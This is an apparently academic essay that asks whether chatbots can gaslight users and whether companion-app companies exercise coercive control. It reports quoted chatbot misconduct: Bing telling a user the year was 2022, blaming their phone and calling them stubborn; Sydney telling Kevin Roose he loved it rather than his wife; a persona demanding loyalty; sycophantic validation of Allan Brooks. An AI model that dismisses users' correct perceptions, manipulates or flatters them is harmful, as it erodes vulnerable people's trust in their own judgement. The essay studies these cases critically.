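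If, as Abramson argues, a gaslighter needn't be aware of his aim, then a chatbot's lack of awareness isn't enough to rule it out as a gaslighter. Someone could then argue that optimization has given the chatbot a functional aim, which is a goal we attribute to a system because its behaviour adapts to reach it, whether or not the system is conscious.

Abramson's defenders can answer that an unconscious desire is still a desire, and that we have ordinary grounds for attributing one to a person. We would look at whether Collier relaxes when Pat gives in, whether he sulks when she wins, and whether he treats his boss the same way. He might also realize one day what he has been doing and be ashamed of it. Nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to these signs. But the view is weakest here, because this answer relies on a theory of what desires are, which the definition of gaslighting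 doesn't supply, and people who think functional aims are real aims will reject it.

The defenders have a stronger argument if they grant, for the sake of argument, that the chatbot has a functional aim, and then ask what that aim is. According to Abramson, a gaslighter who is challenged widens or intensifies his attack on the target's capacities. ChatGPT conceded when Brooks came back with Gemini's verdict. If its behaviour were adapted to destroying his standing to disagree, it would more likely have told him that he had misunderstood Gemini, or that he was in no state to judge. The transcript fits an aim to please him, if it fits any aim, rather than an aim to break his judgment.

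That is one user and one model, and the argument has a gap. Gregory, too, wants Paula's self-doubt only as a means to get the jewels. If a system adapted to keep its users by undermining their self-trust, because people who doubt themselves stay longer, their self-doubt would likewise be a means to an end. Whether training can produce such a system is partly an empirical question. If it can, Abramson's defenders would have to rely on the claim that only creatures with desires can gaslight.

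### Stern on Sydney

The chatbot conversation that people most often compare to gaslighting took place in February 2023, when Kevin Roose of The New York Times was testing Microsoft's new Bing search chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Over about two hours, it told him it loved him and argued that his marriage was a failure. It wrote, "You're not happily married, because you're not happy," and later, "Actually, you're in love with me." Roose had trouble sleeping that night.

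That May, Robin Stern, a psychoanalyst who wrote *The Gaslight Effect*, concluded in *Can AI Gaslight You?* (Stern, 2023) that the conversation contained concrete examples of gaslighting behaviour but was not an abusive gaslighting relationship, because it had a definite start and finish. The distinction is useful because it lets a clinician describe Sydney's messages as gaslighting behaviour without saying that Roose was a victim of abuse.

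It gives Abramson's defenders less support than they might like, however, because Stern's reason is the length of the conversation, not whether Sydney had an aim. Roose could close the window after two hours, but Stern's reason would not apply to someone who had talked with the same companion chatbot for two years. In the same post, she writes that we have already seen AI gaslight people. She says gaslighting differs from anxiety or low self-esteem because another entity is actively trying to make you second-guess yourself, and she names Sydney as that entity. Three years later, she told Michigan Public that gaslighting is "a deliberate effort to undermine my reality". Together, these statements imply that Sydney made a deliberate effort, which Abramson's defenders deny. Stern may not have had that dispute in mind.

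Sydney fails some of the philosophers' other conditions. In the lines that Stern quotes, it told Roose that he was wrong about his own feelings, but it didn't suggest that he was incapable of knowing them. There is also little sign that he trusted it as an authority on his marriage, as Spear would require. A lonely 15-year-old might have trusted it. Stern imagines Sydney telling a teenager that their friends aren't really their friends, which is more worrying because the teenager would be less sure of the truth than Roose was.

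### Whether the user is left without a name for what happened

Critics can challenge the view with a case from Abramson's own 2014 article. A philosophy graduate student moved out of her field after many small incidents that she put down to sexism. When she told fellow students about them, they asked for examples, then argued that she had misinterpreted or overreacted to each one. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, argues that this still seems like gaslighting even if we stipulate that the students were merely being contrary and did not intend to undermine her.

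The same thing could happen with an assistant chatbot in place of the students. The woman describes several incidents, the chatbot offers an innocent explanation for each, and she ends up doubting her ability to read people. If Kirk-Giannini is right about the students, it is hard to see why this case would need a word other than "gaslighting". If Abramson is right, the word doesn't apply, and the woman seems to lose that way of describing what happened to her because she talked to a machine.

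Abramson's defenders can question the intuition about the students. People who rebut every example usually have some stake in the speaker being wrong, and a reader may still suspect such a stake even after the philosopher has stipulated that there is none. Readers have less reason to suspect this of the chatbot, so they may be less tempted to call it a gaslighter.

Their main reply, though, is that other names exist. Abramson points out that we already speak of dismissing people and of not taking them seriously. Philosophers also have "testimonial injustice", Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when a white juror discounts a Black witness. Abramson says people invented "gaslighting" because they lacked a word for trying to get a person not to take herself seriously. If the word also covers ordinary dismissal, we again lack a specific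 word for this.

This view applies to *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors that grades gaslighting by severity. At the mildest level for a counsellor in the role of "enabler", the gaslighting "emerges as a side effect of empathic reflection" that leaves out part of the client's account. Abramson would presumably call that a poor summary rather than gaslighting. At the most severe level, the counsellor tells clients that they are wrong about a real medical or physical danger. This may get someone killed, but "dangerous advice" is an adequate name for it.

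The reply is less convincing for Abramson's own alternatives. Testimonial injustice needs a prejudiced hearer, and "not taking her seriously" suggests someone who could have taken her seriously. If a chatbot can't gaslight because there is nobody there to aim at anything, it isn't clear that it can dismiss anyone either. Terms that don't presuppose a mind, such as bad advice, false information or a defective product, carry over most easily. But they describe what the chatbot produced and leave out what happened to the woman, who no longer trusts her reading of other people. One can say that in a sentence, but a single word would be handier.

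Many of the people Sweet interviewed described learning the term "gaslighting" as a light-bulb moment, because it gave them a name for something confusing that they had been unable to name. Abramson worries about overuse, and told Michigan Public that if everything gets called gaslighting, "nobody takes it seriously anymore". Chatbot users might get the same relief as Sweet's interviewees from learning that the model generates confident sentences about events it never witnessed, so its disagreement was poor evidence against them. That explanation could even work better for some users, because "gaslighting" implies that the chatbot is someone who was working against them, and people who have spent months with a companion chatbot may already believe too readily that it is someone. This is a guess about psychology, and researchers could test it by giving harmed users one explanation or the other.

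Calling something gaslighting also accuses someone, and the alternative terms are less useful for that. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a dilemma in which either chatbots don't really speak and we are fundamentally mistaken about their output, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. *beyond bullshit* comes close to the first option, giving reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of linguistic or moral agent that can apologize. Abramson's defenders can say much the same about gaslighting. On that view, the woman who doubts herself still has an accurate description of what happened, but if she wants to blame someone, it has to be someone other than the chatbot.

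## The view that gaslighting is defined by what it does to its target

Abramson's defenders would say that the woman whose chatbot explained away each incident was not gaslit, because nobody was trying to make her doubt herself. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, thinks gaslighting doesn't require that aim. *Dilemmatic gaslighting* (Kirk-Giannini 2022) defines gaslighting by the choice it forces on the victim, who must either reject what the speaker tells her or doubt her own basic ability to know things.

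If Bella, the wife in Hamilton's play, believes what her husband Jack tells her about the gaslights, she has to conclude that something is badly wrong with how she forms beliefs. If she doesn't believe him, she has to conclude that she can't trust him, which would probably end the marriage. She would face this choice whatever Jack wanted.

In his summary of *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini applies the same reasoning to colleagues who dismiss a woman's report of sexual harassment without trying to manipulate her. He also shares McDonald's worry that it is hard to discover what a gaslighter wanted. Conversations with a chatbot often leave a transcript, but there is no agreed way to find out what the model wanted, if it wanted anything.

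### The conditions

The definition concerns a speaker, a hearer and some particular claim. The speaker gaslights the hearer about that claim if and only if all of the following hold:

1. The speaker intentionally communicates the claim to her.
2. She knows that the claim, if true, gives her good reason to think she lacks basic epistemic competence in some domain, and the speaker is in a position to know this too.
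3. The speaker does not correctly believe the claim with the justification that knowledge requires, and does not correctly believe, with that much justification, that she lacks the competence.
4. She gives significant weight to the speaker's testimony.

Telling yellow from blue in good light is a basic competence. Such competences rarely fail, so even one failure is good evidence that something is wrong with the person.

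The list omits what she stands to lose by rejecting the testimony, a loss that comes from the weight she gives it. If she has relied on someone, rejecting what he says means dealing with the consequences of deciding that he is unreliable, manipulative or even malicious. For chatbots, the potential loss varies enormously between products. Someone who decides that a search engine is unreliable can use another one, but someone who decides the same about a companion chatbot after two years may lose the conversation they look forward to every evening.

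The account also still requires some intention, which makes it harder to apply to chatbots. The gaslighter doesn't have to intend harm, but he does have to intend to tell his target something, and it is disputed whether a chatbot can intend even that. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues against treating chatbots as mere proxies for someone else's speech. To say that a chatbot can gaslight without any intention, we would have to drop the word "intentionally" from the definition. This seems a fair change, since Bella's predicament depends on the message and on her trust in its source. But the word also excluded things like broken thermometers, so the definition would need another way to exclude them.

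An effect-based definition of gaslighting doesn't cover every chatbot disaster. ChatGPT's reassurances to Allan Brooks don't count as gaslighting under this definition either. ChatGPT told him that he was sane and brilliant, and those claims, if true, gave him no reason to doubt his competence.

### Tactics that show up in a transcript

Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, describes two tactics that an outsider can look for, sidestepping and displacing. In her example, Norm is always late to meet his friend Robin, who complains that this is disrespectful. Norm sidesteps, or dodges the evidence against him, by denying it without considering whether she has a point. He could also ridicule her, turn the accusation around or change the subject. He then tells her that she is too sensitive and has a problem with time. This is displacing, because it moves the discussion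 from the evidence to a supposed defect in Robin that explains her complaint. Eventually she wonders whether she is being too inflexible.

Stark is among the philosophers who require an aim. She holds that manipulation always has one, though the manipulator may be unaware of it. But a reader can find both tactics in a chat log without deciding whether there was an aim. Her remaining requirements are that the target's judgment is justifiable and the gaslighter's is not, and the reader can often check these against the facts.

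Gaslighting is harder to spot when it involves the choice of words. Podosky (2021), in *Gaslighting, first- and second-order*, distinguishes disputes about whether a shared concept applies from disputes about which concept to use. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her boyfriend is controlling because he reads her messages. If the chatbot replies that reading messages doesn't amount to control, they disagree about whether the concept applies, and the reply would be first-order gaslighting if it is apt to make her doubt her ability to interpret things. If it replies that "protective" is the better word, she may start to doubt the concept she was using to understand her life, and with it her ability to interpret things. Podosky calls this second-order gaslighting and thinks it is often unintentional, because whether it happens depends on the surrounding circumstances. He argues that it reliably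 leads to psychological and practical control.

A chatbot seems well placed to do this by accident, because it suggests words to people who came to it unsure how to describe something. Losing a word can matter a good deal when the word in dispute is "gaslighting" itself. *Are you gaslighting me?* argues that people who can identify gaslighting may not be immune to its effects but can at least name it as unjust. Still, a suggested word is often just a better one, and a definition that treats every suggestion as suspect would be useless. Podosky's test is whether the exchange is apt to make the hearer doubt her own powers of interpretation.

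### Learning from surprise

In *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (Personality and Social Psychology Review, 2025), the psychologists Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz proposed a mechanism for how someone could come to accept such a doubt. The model, which Klein explains in McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), starts from prediction error minimization, the idea that the mind constantly predicts what will happen and adjusts its expectations when it is wrong.

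People expect those they love or trust to behave in certain ways. In Klein's model, the gaslighter does something surprising, then suggests that the target is surprised because her grip on reality is poor. She could revise her opinion of him instead, but she trusts him, and people rely on those close to them for their sense of what is real. After enough repetitions, she comes to believe that she doesn't understand the world well. The model doesn't require her to be unusually vulnerable, and Klein thinks gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person. He also says that researchers still have to validate the model's components.

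The mechanism requires the target's trust, a surprise, an explanation that blames her, and repetition, but it doesn't require a motive. A companion app could surprise her when the company replaces the underlying model and the persona's manner changes overnight. It could then blame her by replying that nothing has changed and she must be tired.

In human gaslighting, a motive keeps the blame on the target. Klein describes gaslighters as using surprise "to direct the learning" of their targets. A husband with something to hide will fault his wife's memory every time because it always suits him. If a chatbot faults a user's memory one day and apologizes the next, the same learning process should teach her, correctly, that the chatbot is erratic. So under the model, gaslighting can occur without a motive only if something else makes the blame consistent, such as a steady bias from training, if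 training produces one.

### Bing and the year 2022

The best-known example comes from the Bing chatbot in February 2023, a few days before it argued with Kevin Roose about his marriage. A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked it where the new *Avatar* film was showing and posted screenshots of the conversation. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced much of the text in *Bing* (2023) and judged the screenshots genuine because they fitted other odd exchanges appearing at the time.

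Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. At this point it had only made a mistake. The user then pointed out that 2022 is not in the future if the year is 2023. Bing agreed, but it still claimed the film wasn't out and changed the correct date instead, writing that it had meant 12 February 2022.

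The user insisted that it was 2023. Bing suggested checking the date on a device, added that "maybe you are confused or mistaken", and wrote, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." This is a mild form of displacing. When the user reported that their phone showed 2023, Bing answered that the phone might have the wrong settings or a virus. This is a fairly pure case of sidestepping, because Bing dismissed the result of a test it had proposed.

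The user then argued that Bing was wrong because it was new. Bing replied that it had been around since 2009, and offered to show evidence that the year was 2022 but didn't show any. After another round, the user asked why it sounded aggressive. Bing answered that it sounded "assertive", and that the user was being "unreasonable and stubborn". This reply may be the closest the exchange comes to gaslighting, because the user's impression of the tone was accurate but, unlike the year, couldn't be checked on a phone.

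By the end, Bing had accused the user of trying to deceive it. It offered three options, with buttons for the first two: admit the error and apologize, stop arguing, or start again with "a better attitude".

Both of Stark's tactics are plainly there, and Bing lacks the defence that she gives Norm in one of her examples. Norm is late, but a bug in his calendar app shows that he is on time. Stark says he isn't gaslighting Robin when he denies being late, because he has evidence for what he says. Bing's leaked instructions, which Willison also reproduces, put the end of the model's internal knowledge somewhere in 2021, which one might compare to Norm's faulty calendar. But Bing had already given the right date a few lines earlier in the same conversation, so it had evidence against its claim.

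Explaining Bing's insistence that the year was 2022 doesn't require a motive. Microsoft explained Bing's strange conversations by saying that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person asking, which can produce "a style we didn't intend" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech*, 2023). That explanation fits this case badly, because the user's messages were short and mild. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) offers a better one, that a chatbot's expressions of confidence may have more to do with sycophancy and with consistency with its own earlier output than with accuracy. Bing was hardly being sycophantic, but once a conversation contains several firm statements that the year is 2022, another is likely to follow, and the model tends to keep arguing once a quarrel has started. Microsoft told Fortune that it expected mistakes during the preview (Pringle,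 *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, 2023).

On Kirk-Giannini's account, this was not gaslighting, though Willison and many others called it that. The user did not face the dilemma. Bing's claim was false and of the right type, since an adult who is wrong about the year, even after checking a phone, has good reason to worry about their mind. But the user gave Bing's testimony hardly any weight, having told it that it was new and wrong, and rejecting it meant only having to start a new conversation.

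People who define gaslighting without reference to intention disagree about failed attempts like this one. *Workplace gaslighting* (Popat and Pandey, 2026), a review of 58 articles, separates gaslighting behaviour from the experience of being gaslit. The behaviour must trivialize someone's concerns and be capable of causing harm, but the definition doesn't require proof of intent. Self-doubt in the target depends on an imbalance of power and may never appear. Extended from workplaces to chatbots, this distinction would mean that Bing produced gaslighting behaviour but the user was not gaslit. Adair is stricter and holds that tactics are not gaslighting unless they affect the victim, for example by causing self-doubt, because otherwise the word would cover ordinary disagreement and dismissal.

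Raja Rosenhagen's *Gaslighting as Normative Manipulation* (2026), published in Synthese, is subtitled "A Norm-Relative Success Account". In philosophy, a success term such as "persuade" applies only when the act works, so the subtitle suggests that gaslighting, too, has to work on its target. But if Stark is right that manipulation always has an aim, calling gaslighting "manipulation" could mean that it also requires one.

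### When there is no calendar to check

The phone matters because the user has to decide which of two conflicting sources is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that phones show the wrong date one time in 10,000, and the user thinks a new chatbot gets it wrong one time in 100. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the chatbot is wrong.

Now suppose the dispute is over what she told a companion app three weeks ago. She thinks she misremembers such things one time in five, and that the app, which keeps notes, is wrong one time in 20. By her estimates, if exactly one of them is right, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 that the mistake is hers, so it is reasonable for her to defer to the app. But if the app is wrong far more often than she thinks, the same sound reasoning will repeatedly lead her to a false conclusion about her own memory.

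Bing had a similar dispute with a user, Adam Desrosiers, in an exchange collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #1*. It insisted that some text it had produced matched a story he had written. When he disagreed, it asked, "Why do you think you know the story you wrote", and whether he could prove it. A writer can usually check his own file, but the user of a companion app may have only the record kept by the app, which is the other party to the dispute.

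A patient who guesses wrong about whether her pain is a symptom of a particular disease has no reason to doubt her basic faculties, because that is a question for experts. But she ought to know whether she is in pain. If a chatbot wrongly rules out the disease, it has given her bad medical advice, but if it tells her the pain is imaginary, she faces something like Bella's choice, especially if she consulted it because she trusts it more than her doctor.

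Relationships are harder to check than either, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to gaslight someone about them. Kirk-Giannini imagines a Professor Plum who smirks at a department colloquium. One colleague thinks Plum has a devastating objection to the speaker, and another thinks he has stolen a bottle of the reception wine again. Neither gaslights the other by insisting on their own reading, because the smirk was cryptic and a competent person could misread it. Similarly, a chatbot can suggest that a boyfriend's curt message was innocent without questioning the user's competence, but it does question it if it says "You always think people are against you."

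Kirk-Giannini advises that before people challenge someone's account of her own experience, they should ask whether they are in a position to know what happened better than she does. A chatbot that has read only one side of a quarrel is almost never in that position.

### Whether the definition covers too much

In every disagreement, the hearer has to reject what she hears or change her mind. Kirk-Giannini originally distinguished gaslighting from ordinary disagreement by requiring that it call a "basic" competence of the target into question. If one palaeontologist tells another that her theory of the dinosaurs' extinction is implausible, he doesn't call any basic competence into question, so he isn't gaslighting her.

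Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, showed that this fix excludes too much. He added details to the case of a graduate student whose peers explain away the sexism she reports. In his version, the student, Paula, bases her view partly on complicated statistics, and her peers know she is right. They tell her that women have all the basic competences but can't do advanced statistical reasoning, and she begins to wonder whether they have a point. This looks like a clear case of gaslighting, but the 2022 definition excludes it because advanced statistics is not a basic competence.

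In his 2025 reply, Kirk-Giannini accepts the example and deletes "basic" from the definition. He argues that the definition still excludes the palaeontologists because a claim threatens someone's competence only if it would be good evidence that she lacks it, a requirement he had overlooked. He calls such a claim a strong challenge. Experts often make mistakes about dinosaurs, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. "Women can't do this kind of statistics" implies outright that Paula is incompetent. If her peers had said only that her statistics must have gone wrong somewhere this time, he thinks they would have been bullshitting rather than gaslighting her. He leaves open exactly what makes a challenge strong.

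This test works well for chatbots. Assistants often correct people's code, arithmetic and history, and some of the corrections are wrong. Almost none of them is a strong challenge to the user's competence, so the definition doesn't count every false correction as abuse. When a correction is a strong challenge, you can usually tell from its wording.

An unpublished part of a longer draft of *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* goes much further. It would also drop the condition about justified belief and accept that gaslighting is far more widespread than people think. Hill compares this to discovering that each sip from a copper mug somehow kills a distant child. Hill argues that we would then have to admit we had been killing children, and that it would be wrong to redefine "killing" to avoid this conclusion. But the change has a serious drawback, because a doctor who correctly and gently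 tells a patient that her memory is failing would then be gaslighting her.

Kirk-Giannini keeps the condition, so the doctor does not count as a gaslighter. But if a chatbot has no beliefs, it never believes anything correctly and with good justification, so it meets the condition whatever it writes, even when it writes the truth. When Gemini rejected Brooks's theory, he took the verdict seriously. He had been convinced of the theory for three weeks, so the verdict arguably gave him good reason to doubt that he could tell a discovery from a fantasy. If "intentionally" were also removed, the definition would imply that Gemini gaslit him by correctly rejecting his theory. A version for chatbots should depend instead on whether the claim was true and whether the system is reliable on such matters.

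### Whether a faulty instrument could gaslight

A broken thermometer that shows a normal temperature can make a feverish person who trusts it doubt how ill she feels, but nobody would say that it gaslit her. The original definition excludes the thermometer because it doesn't intentionally communicate anything. A definition that drops this requirement to include chatbots needs another way to exclude the thermometer.

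Stark's tactics suggest an answer, which is that the definition could require the source to respond to the target's objections and attribute them to a defect in her. A thermometer shows the same number when someone doubts it, and she can check it against another one or throw it away. Bing answered each doubt with a new explanation of why the user was mistaken, first citing the phone's settings and later the user's character. These replies are visible in the transcript, so the requirement can be applied without a theory of machine minds.

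Britain's Post Office scandal is a useful test of this view. From about 2000, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and the organization prosecuted hundreds of branch managers. Many covered the supposed losses with their own money, and some came to doubt their own bookkeeping. It seems natural to say that the Post Office gaslit them, but strange to say that Horizon did. Horizon produced the false figures, but people told the managers that nobody else was having trouble. A chatbot can do both, giving a user a false figure and then, when she objects, telling her that the mistake is hers.

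## The view that the company is the controlling party

Some critics of chatbots argue that the company is the controlling party and the chatbot is its means of control. They think it is a mistake to look for the abuser inside the model, because the company designs the product, records how people use it and takes their money. They reason about companies in the same way that people can blame the Post Office for relying on its Horizon software without deciding what the software intended.

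The charge is closer to coercive control than to gaslighting, so it depends on what coercive control is. The most influential answer comes from the sociologist Evan Stark. (The philosopher Stark, whose tactics of sidestepping and displacing fitted the Bing conversation, is someone else.)

### Stark's theory

In the early 1970s, a woman hiding from her husband in Stark's home told him that "violence wasn't the worst part", he recalls in *From domestic violence to coercive control* (Oxford University Press). His early research equated abuse with assault, but he came to think that assaults matter mainly as part of a continuing strategy to subordinate women. According to *Women are safe only when they are free and equal*, he credited his colleague Anne Flitcraft as co-creator of the idea of coercive control, a term that had earlier described the treatment of hostages and prisoners of war. Their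 captors are often organizations, so applying the concept to a company is closer to its earlier use than it may sound.

Stark and Hester (2019), in *Coercive Control*, restate Stark's definitions of coercion and control. Coercion is "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response", and control consists of "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". A man who threatens to hit his partner unless she stays in is coercing her. If he keeps the only car key and bank card, he is controlling her and hardly needs to threaten. Stark says the two together produce a "condition of unfreedom" that victims experience as entrapment. He therefore called coercive control a liberty crime, whose main injury is the loss of freedom.

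*Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* divides Stark's tactics in the same way. Violence and intimidation are direct, while isolation, deprivation, exploitation and close regulation of everyday life are indirect and make the victim dependent. Humiliation often accompanies both. The abuser develops the mixture by trial and error, using what he knows about the particular woman, so no two cases look quite alike.

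Sexual inequality makes coercive control easier for a male abuser. Stark argues that abusive men mainly regulate how women dress, cook, clean and look after children, which women already do by default because they are women. If she also earns less, he can more easily make her dependent on him, and outsiders may mistake his rules for an ordinary marriage. Stark thought this inequality distinguished the coercive control of women from similar conduct in institutions. But Catherine Donovan and Marianne Hester's survey of 746 LGBT people in Britain found coercive control in same-sex relationships too, so the inequality need not be between a man and a woman.

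The theory also shifts attention from single incidents to a course of conduct. In Northumberland, Hester and a colleague found that criminal sanctions were no more likely after a man's 50th offence than after his first, because police treated every call as new, and each incident looked minor. Applied to chatbots, this approach would mean that a company could not excuse a harmful pattern because each message was mild, and that a critic could not condemn the company on the basis of its worst screenshot alone.

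A study of 965 separated couples in court-ordered mediation in Arizona supports Stark's emphasis on control. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had lived with moderate to high coercive control but little or no physical violence during the marriage. That is a good reason to worry about control before any violence happens. This reason doesn't apply to chatbots, though, because a company doesn't use or threaten violence against a customer who deletes its app.

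### Whether coercive control requires intent

Beckwith, Lowe and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of coercive control in their *Coercive Control Literature Review* for the Australian government. Some researchers treat it as the context in which abuse happens, others as one tactic among several. The review's glossary describes it as conduct generally "intended to dominate and control another person". But the review also describes a survey of 15,000 Australian women that counted a woman as a victim if she had experienced at least three kinds of behaviour from a list within three months, whatever her partner intended.

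Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon (2019), in *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, discuss a 2017 review that identified 22 ways of defining and measuring coercive control. The review found some agreement on three features: the abuser acts intentionally, the victim perceives the behaviour as negative, and the abuser can back it with a credible threat. Lagdon, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Public Understanding of Coercive Control in Northern Ireland*, link the difficulty of measuring coercive control to its dependence on the perpetrator's motives, and mention an alternative that starts from the victim's experience.

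Companies fit these three features poorly. Whether they intend to control users is disputed, they have little to threaten users with, and many users are fond of their companion. A contented user could still be worse off, just as someone who defends a controlling husband can be. But if the definition includes the victim's perception, that user would count as a victim only after he came to see the relationship differently.

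Defenders of the view have a stronger case under a definition that Stark helped write for a British government consultation in 2013, and which he quotes in the piece for Oxford University Press. It covers conduct, "knowingly undertaken", that makes someone subordinate or dependent by isolating them, exploiting their resources "for personal gain", removing their means of escape and regulating their everyday lives. It doesn't mention hatred or fear. A company that knew its product was doing this to some users, and continued because it was profitable, could in principle meet the definition. The exact wording matters because *Women are safe only when they are free and equal* reports Stark's definition as a course of "malevolent" conduct, and it is hard to believe that the makers of companion apps bear their customers malice.

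A harm could fall outside the definition of coercive control and still be serious. Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2023), in *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, combined data from 45 studies and found, contrary to their expectation, that coercive control was no more strongly linked to mental illness than psychological abuse in general. The correlation with post-traumatic stress was 0.32 for coercive control and 0.34 for psychological abuse, and the correlations with depression were 0.27 and 0.33. If a chatbot's insults turn out to be emotional abuse without control, these results give no reason to take them less seriously.

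### Who controls whom, and what for

The phrase "corporate coercive control" comes from the human-rights barrister Susie Alegre, who used it once, in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024). She wrote that the boom in companion chatbots was more like this than like a cure for loneliness. She argues that companies control lonely people, the bereaved and children through chatbots that try to separate them from those they love. She says less about how a company gains from any particular conversation. One of her examples is Microsoft's search chatbot, Sydney, telling Kevin Roose that he didn't love his wife. This weakens her case, because Microsoft had no obvious use for a chatbot that upset a reporter.

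*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) explains in more detail how the control might work. It starts from Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which the thing someone pursues to become happy keeps them from happiness. A lonely man signs up for an AI companion, which rewards him for confiding in it. The developer can change its personality, rules and features without his consent, while he has no comparable power over the developer. He gets less practice with people, who are more demanding, and so comes to need the app more. Muldoon and Parke argue that the developer, which wants engagement and revenue, can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

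The claim about one-sided power is well supported. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, some users were so distressed that forum moderators posted suicide-prevention information. The claim about profit is weaker, because companion apps seem to earn little from long use at present. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that the apps earn about three cents per hour of use. At that rate, a user who talked for three hours every day would bring in about $33 a year. Ark thought advertising could raise the hourly figure fivefold, which would bring the yearly total to about $164. Muldoon and Parke leave out general-purpose models because the incentives behind them are markedly different, so their account doesn't cover what ChatGPT said to Allan Brooks or Adam Raine.

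Some critics call the wider business "intimacy capitalism". They argue that companies gain power over everyone who confides in a commercial product by recording their moods and desires, and use that power to sell these users things or to sell their data. Muldoon and Parke report that a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots found that more than 90% sold user data to third parties. This is a serious complaint about exploitation and privacy, but a company can sell someone's secrets without making that person subordinate to anyone.

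Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that as companies gain control of intimacy, they also gain opportunities for control through it. A company that supplies millions of people with a confidant can influence what they expect from a partner and how they understand themselves. It cultivates that closeness to gain attention, retention and data. Because the argument is about power, it holds even if no company has yet abused its position, and it leads them to propose a general duty of care. However, they compare the resulting harms to pollution and say that such harms don't require malicious intent. A factory owner who poisons a river has wronged the people downstream but doesn't control them. If pollution is the right comparison, Stark's theory isn't needed to explain the harm.

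In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington emphasizes that people who become attached to an AI companion become vulnerable, even though she accepts that only the human in the relationship feels anything. Family law often intervenes to shift a balance of power that lets one person harm another. She would apply that lesson to technology companies, most of which she thinks are trying to make money by commercializing relationships. She doesn't treat every relationship with a companion as bad. New York State gives companion devices to lonely older people, who report good experiences.

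The analogy with family law is imperfect because in a marriage, the person with the power is usually also the person one is attached to. Replika's users love a persona, and probably few of them have strong feelings about Luka, the company that runs it, until an update goes wrong. An organized romance scam may be a closer parallel. The boss pays people to write loving messages and never speaks to the victim, but nobody would blame only the writers, and the boss would still be responsible if a chatbot replaced them. This seems to be the best case for treating the company as the abuser, because it explains how someone can exploit love that is directed at someone else. The difference is that a scam victim believes a real man loves her, whereas Fraser and colleagues note that users of companion chatbots typically know they aren't talking to a person.

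### Stark's tactics and the features of chatbots

| Tactic | Closest feature or behaviour of a chatbot | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | A persona that competes with the user's partner or friends, and is available day and night | It can't lock a door, take a phone or forbid a visit |
| Intimidation | Threatening characters, or a persona that says it would die without the user | It can't carry out a threat |
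| Degradation | Insults, such as those in Kentucky's complaint | Most chatbots flatter their users, and insults give customers a reason to leave |
| Regulation of daily life | Unprompted messages that invite the user back | It sets no rules about clothes, food or money |
| Deprivation | The company changes the persona or reserves romance for paying users | Users lose something the company supplied, and keep their home, income and transport |
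| Exploitation | Paid extras whose appeal depends on affection, and sale of intimate data | Close match, though users can usually see the price of the extras |
| Surveillance | Saved conversations and notes about the user | Users volunteer most of it, and the company doesn't use it to catch them disobeying |

Of the features of coercive control, exploitation fits companies best. Muldoon and Parke describe a companion that sent a user an unrequested voice message, with a note that it felt "a bit intimate". The user had to pay to hear it. A human partner who charged for that would seem calculating at the very least. Abusers also rely on what they know about a particular person, and a companion app may similarly hold years of someone's confessions. Companies can improve a product by trial and error, much as an abuser improves his methods, although they usually do so across thousands of users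 at once.

Fear is the largest gap between coercive control and what the company does. Lohmann and colleagues describe victims of coercive control as living in terror and entrapment. *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself* (Kassing and Collins, 2025), a study of 15 Australian women, traces the trauma to threat and restraint. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?*, a review of research on psychological coercion, notes that many victims suffer no violence but constantly fear upsetting the abuser, who might shout at them, humiliate them or ignore them. They watch their own behaviour to prevent this. A user could conceivably become this careful around a moody persona. Users are more likely to fear that the company will change or delete the companion, as Replika's users had reason to. But a company that changes its product without warning isn't using that fear to make users do anything.

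An abuser also gives orders and punishes disobedience. Beckwith and colleagues report that, in a survey of 1,261 Australians who said they had experienced coercive control, 64% had lived under rules for their day-to-day life and 52% had been threatened with harm if they broke the abuser's rules. A chatbot user has no obvious rule to break. Someone who talks to Replika for five minutes instead of two hours may get a sad message, but he doesn't lose his phone. The nearest thing to a penalty is that a user who stops paying may lose the romantic relationship, just as subscribers to any service lose paid features when they stop paying.

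Jealousy is more complicated, because chatbots do write jealous messages. Alegre quotes one that a Character.AI persona sent to Sewell Setzer, which told him to "stay loyal to me" and not to entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women. The message is possessive, but nothing suggests that anyone at Character.AI minded whether he had a girlfriend. Unlike a jealous husband, a company that wants more of someone's time has no romantic rival, and it gains as much from hours taken from television as from hours taken from a partner.

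The company has a commercial motive, but the persona produces the lines that sound abusive. In a violent marriage, the same man has the motive and says the words. To connect the company's motive to the persona's lines, one would have to show that the company chose those lines or kept them after learning their effects.

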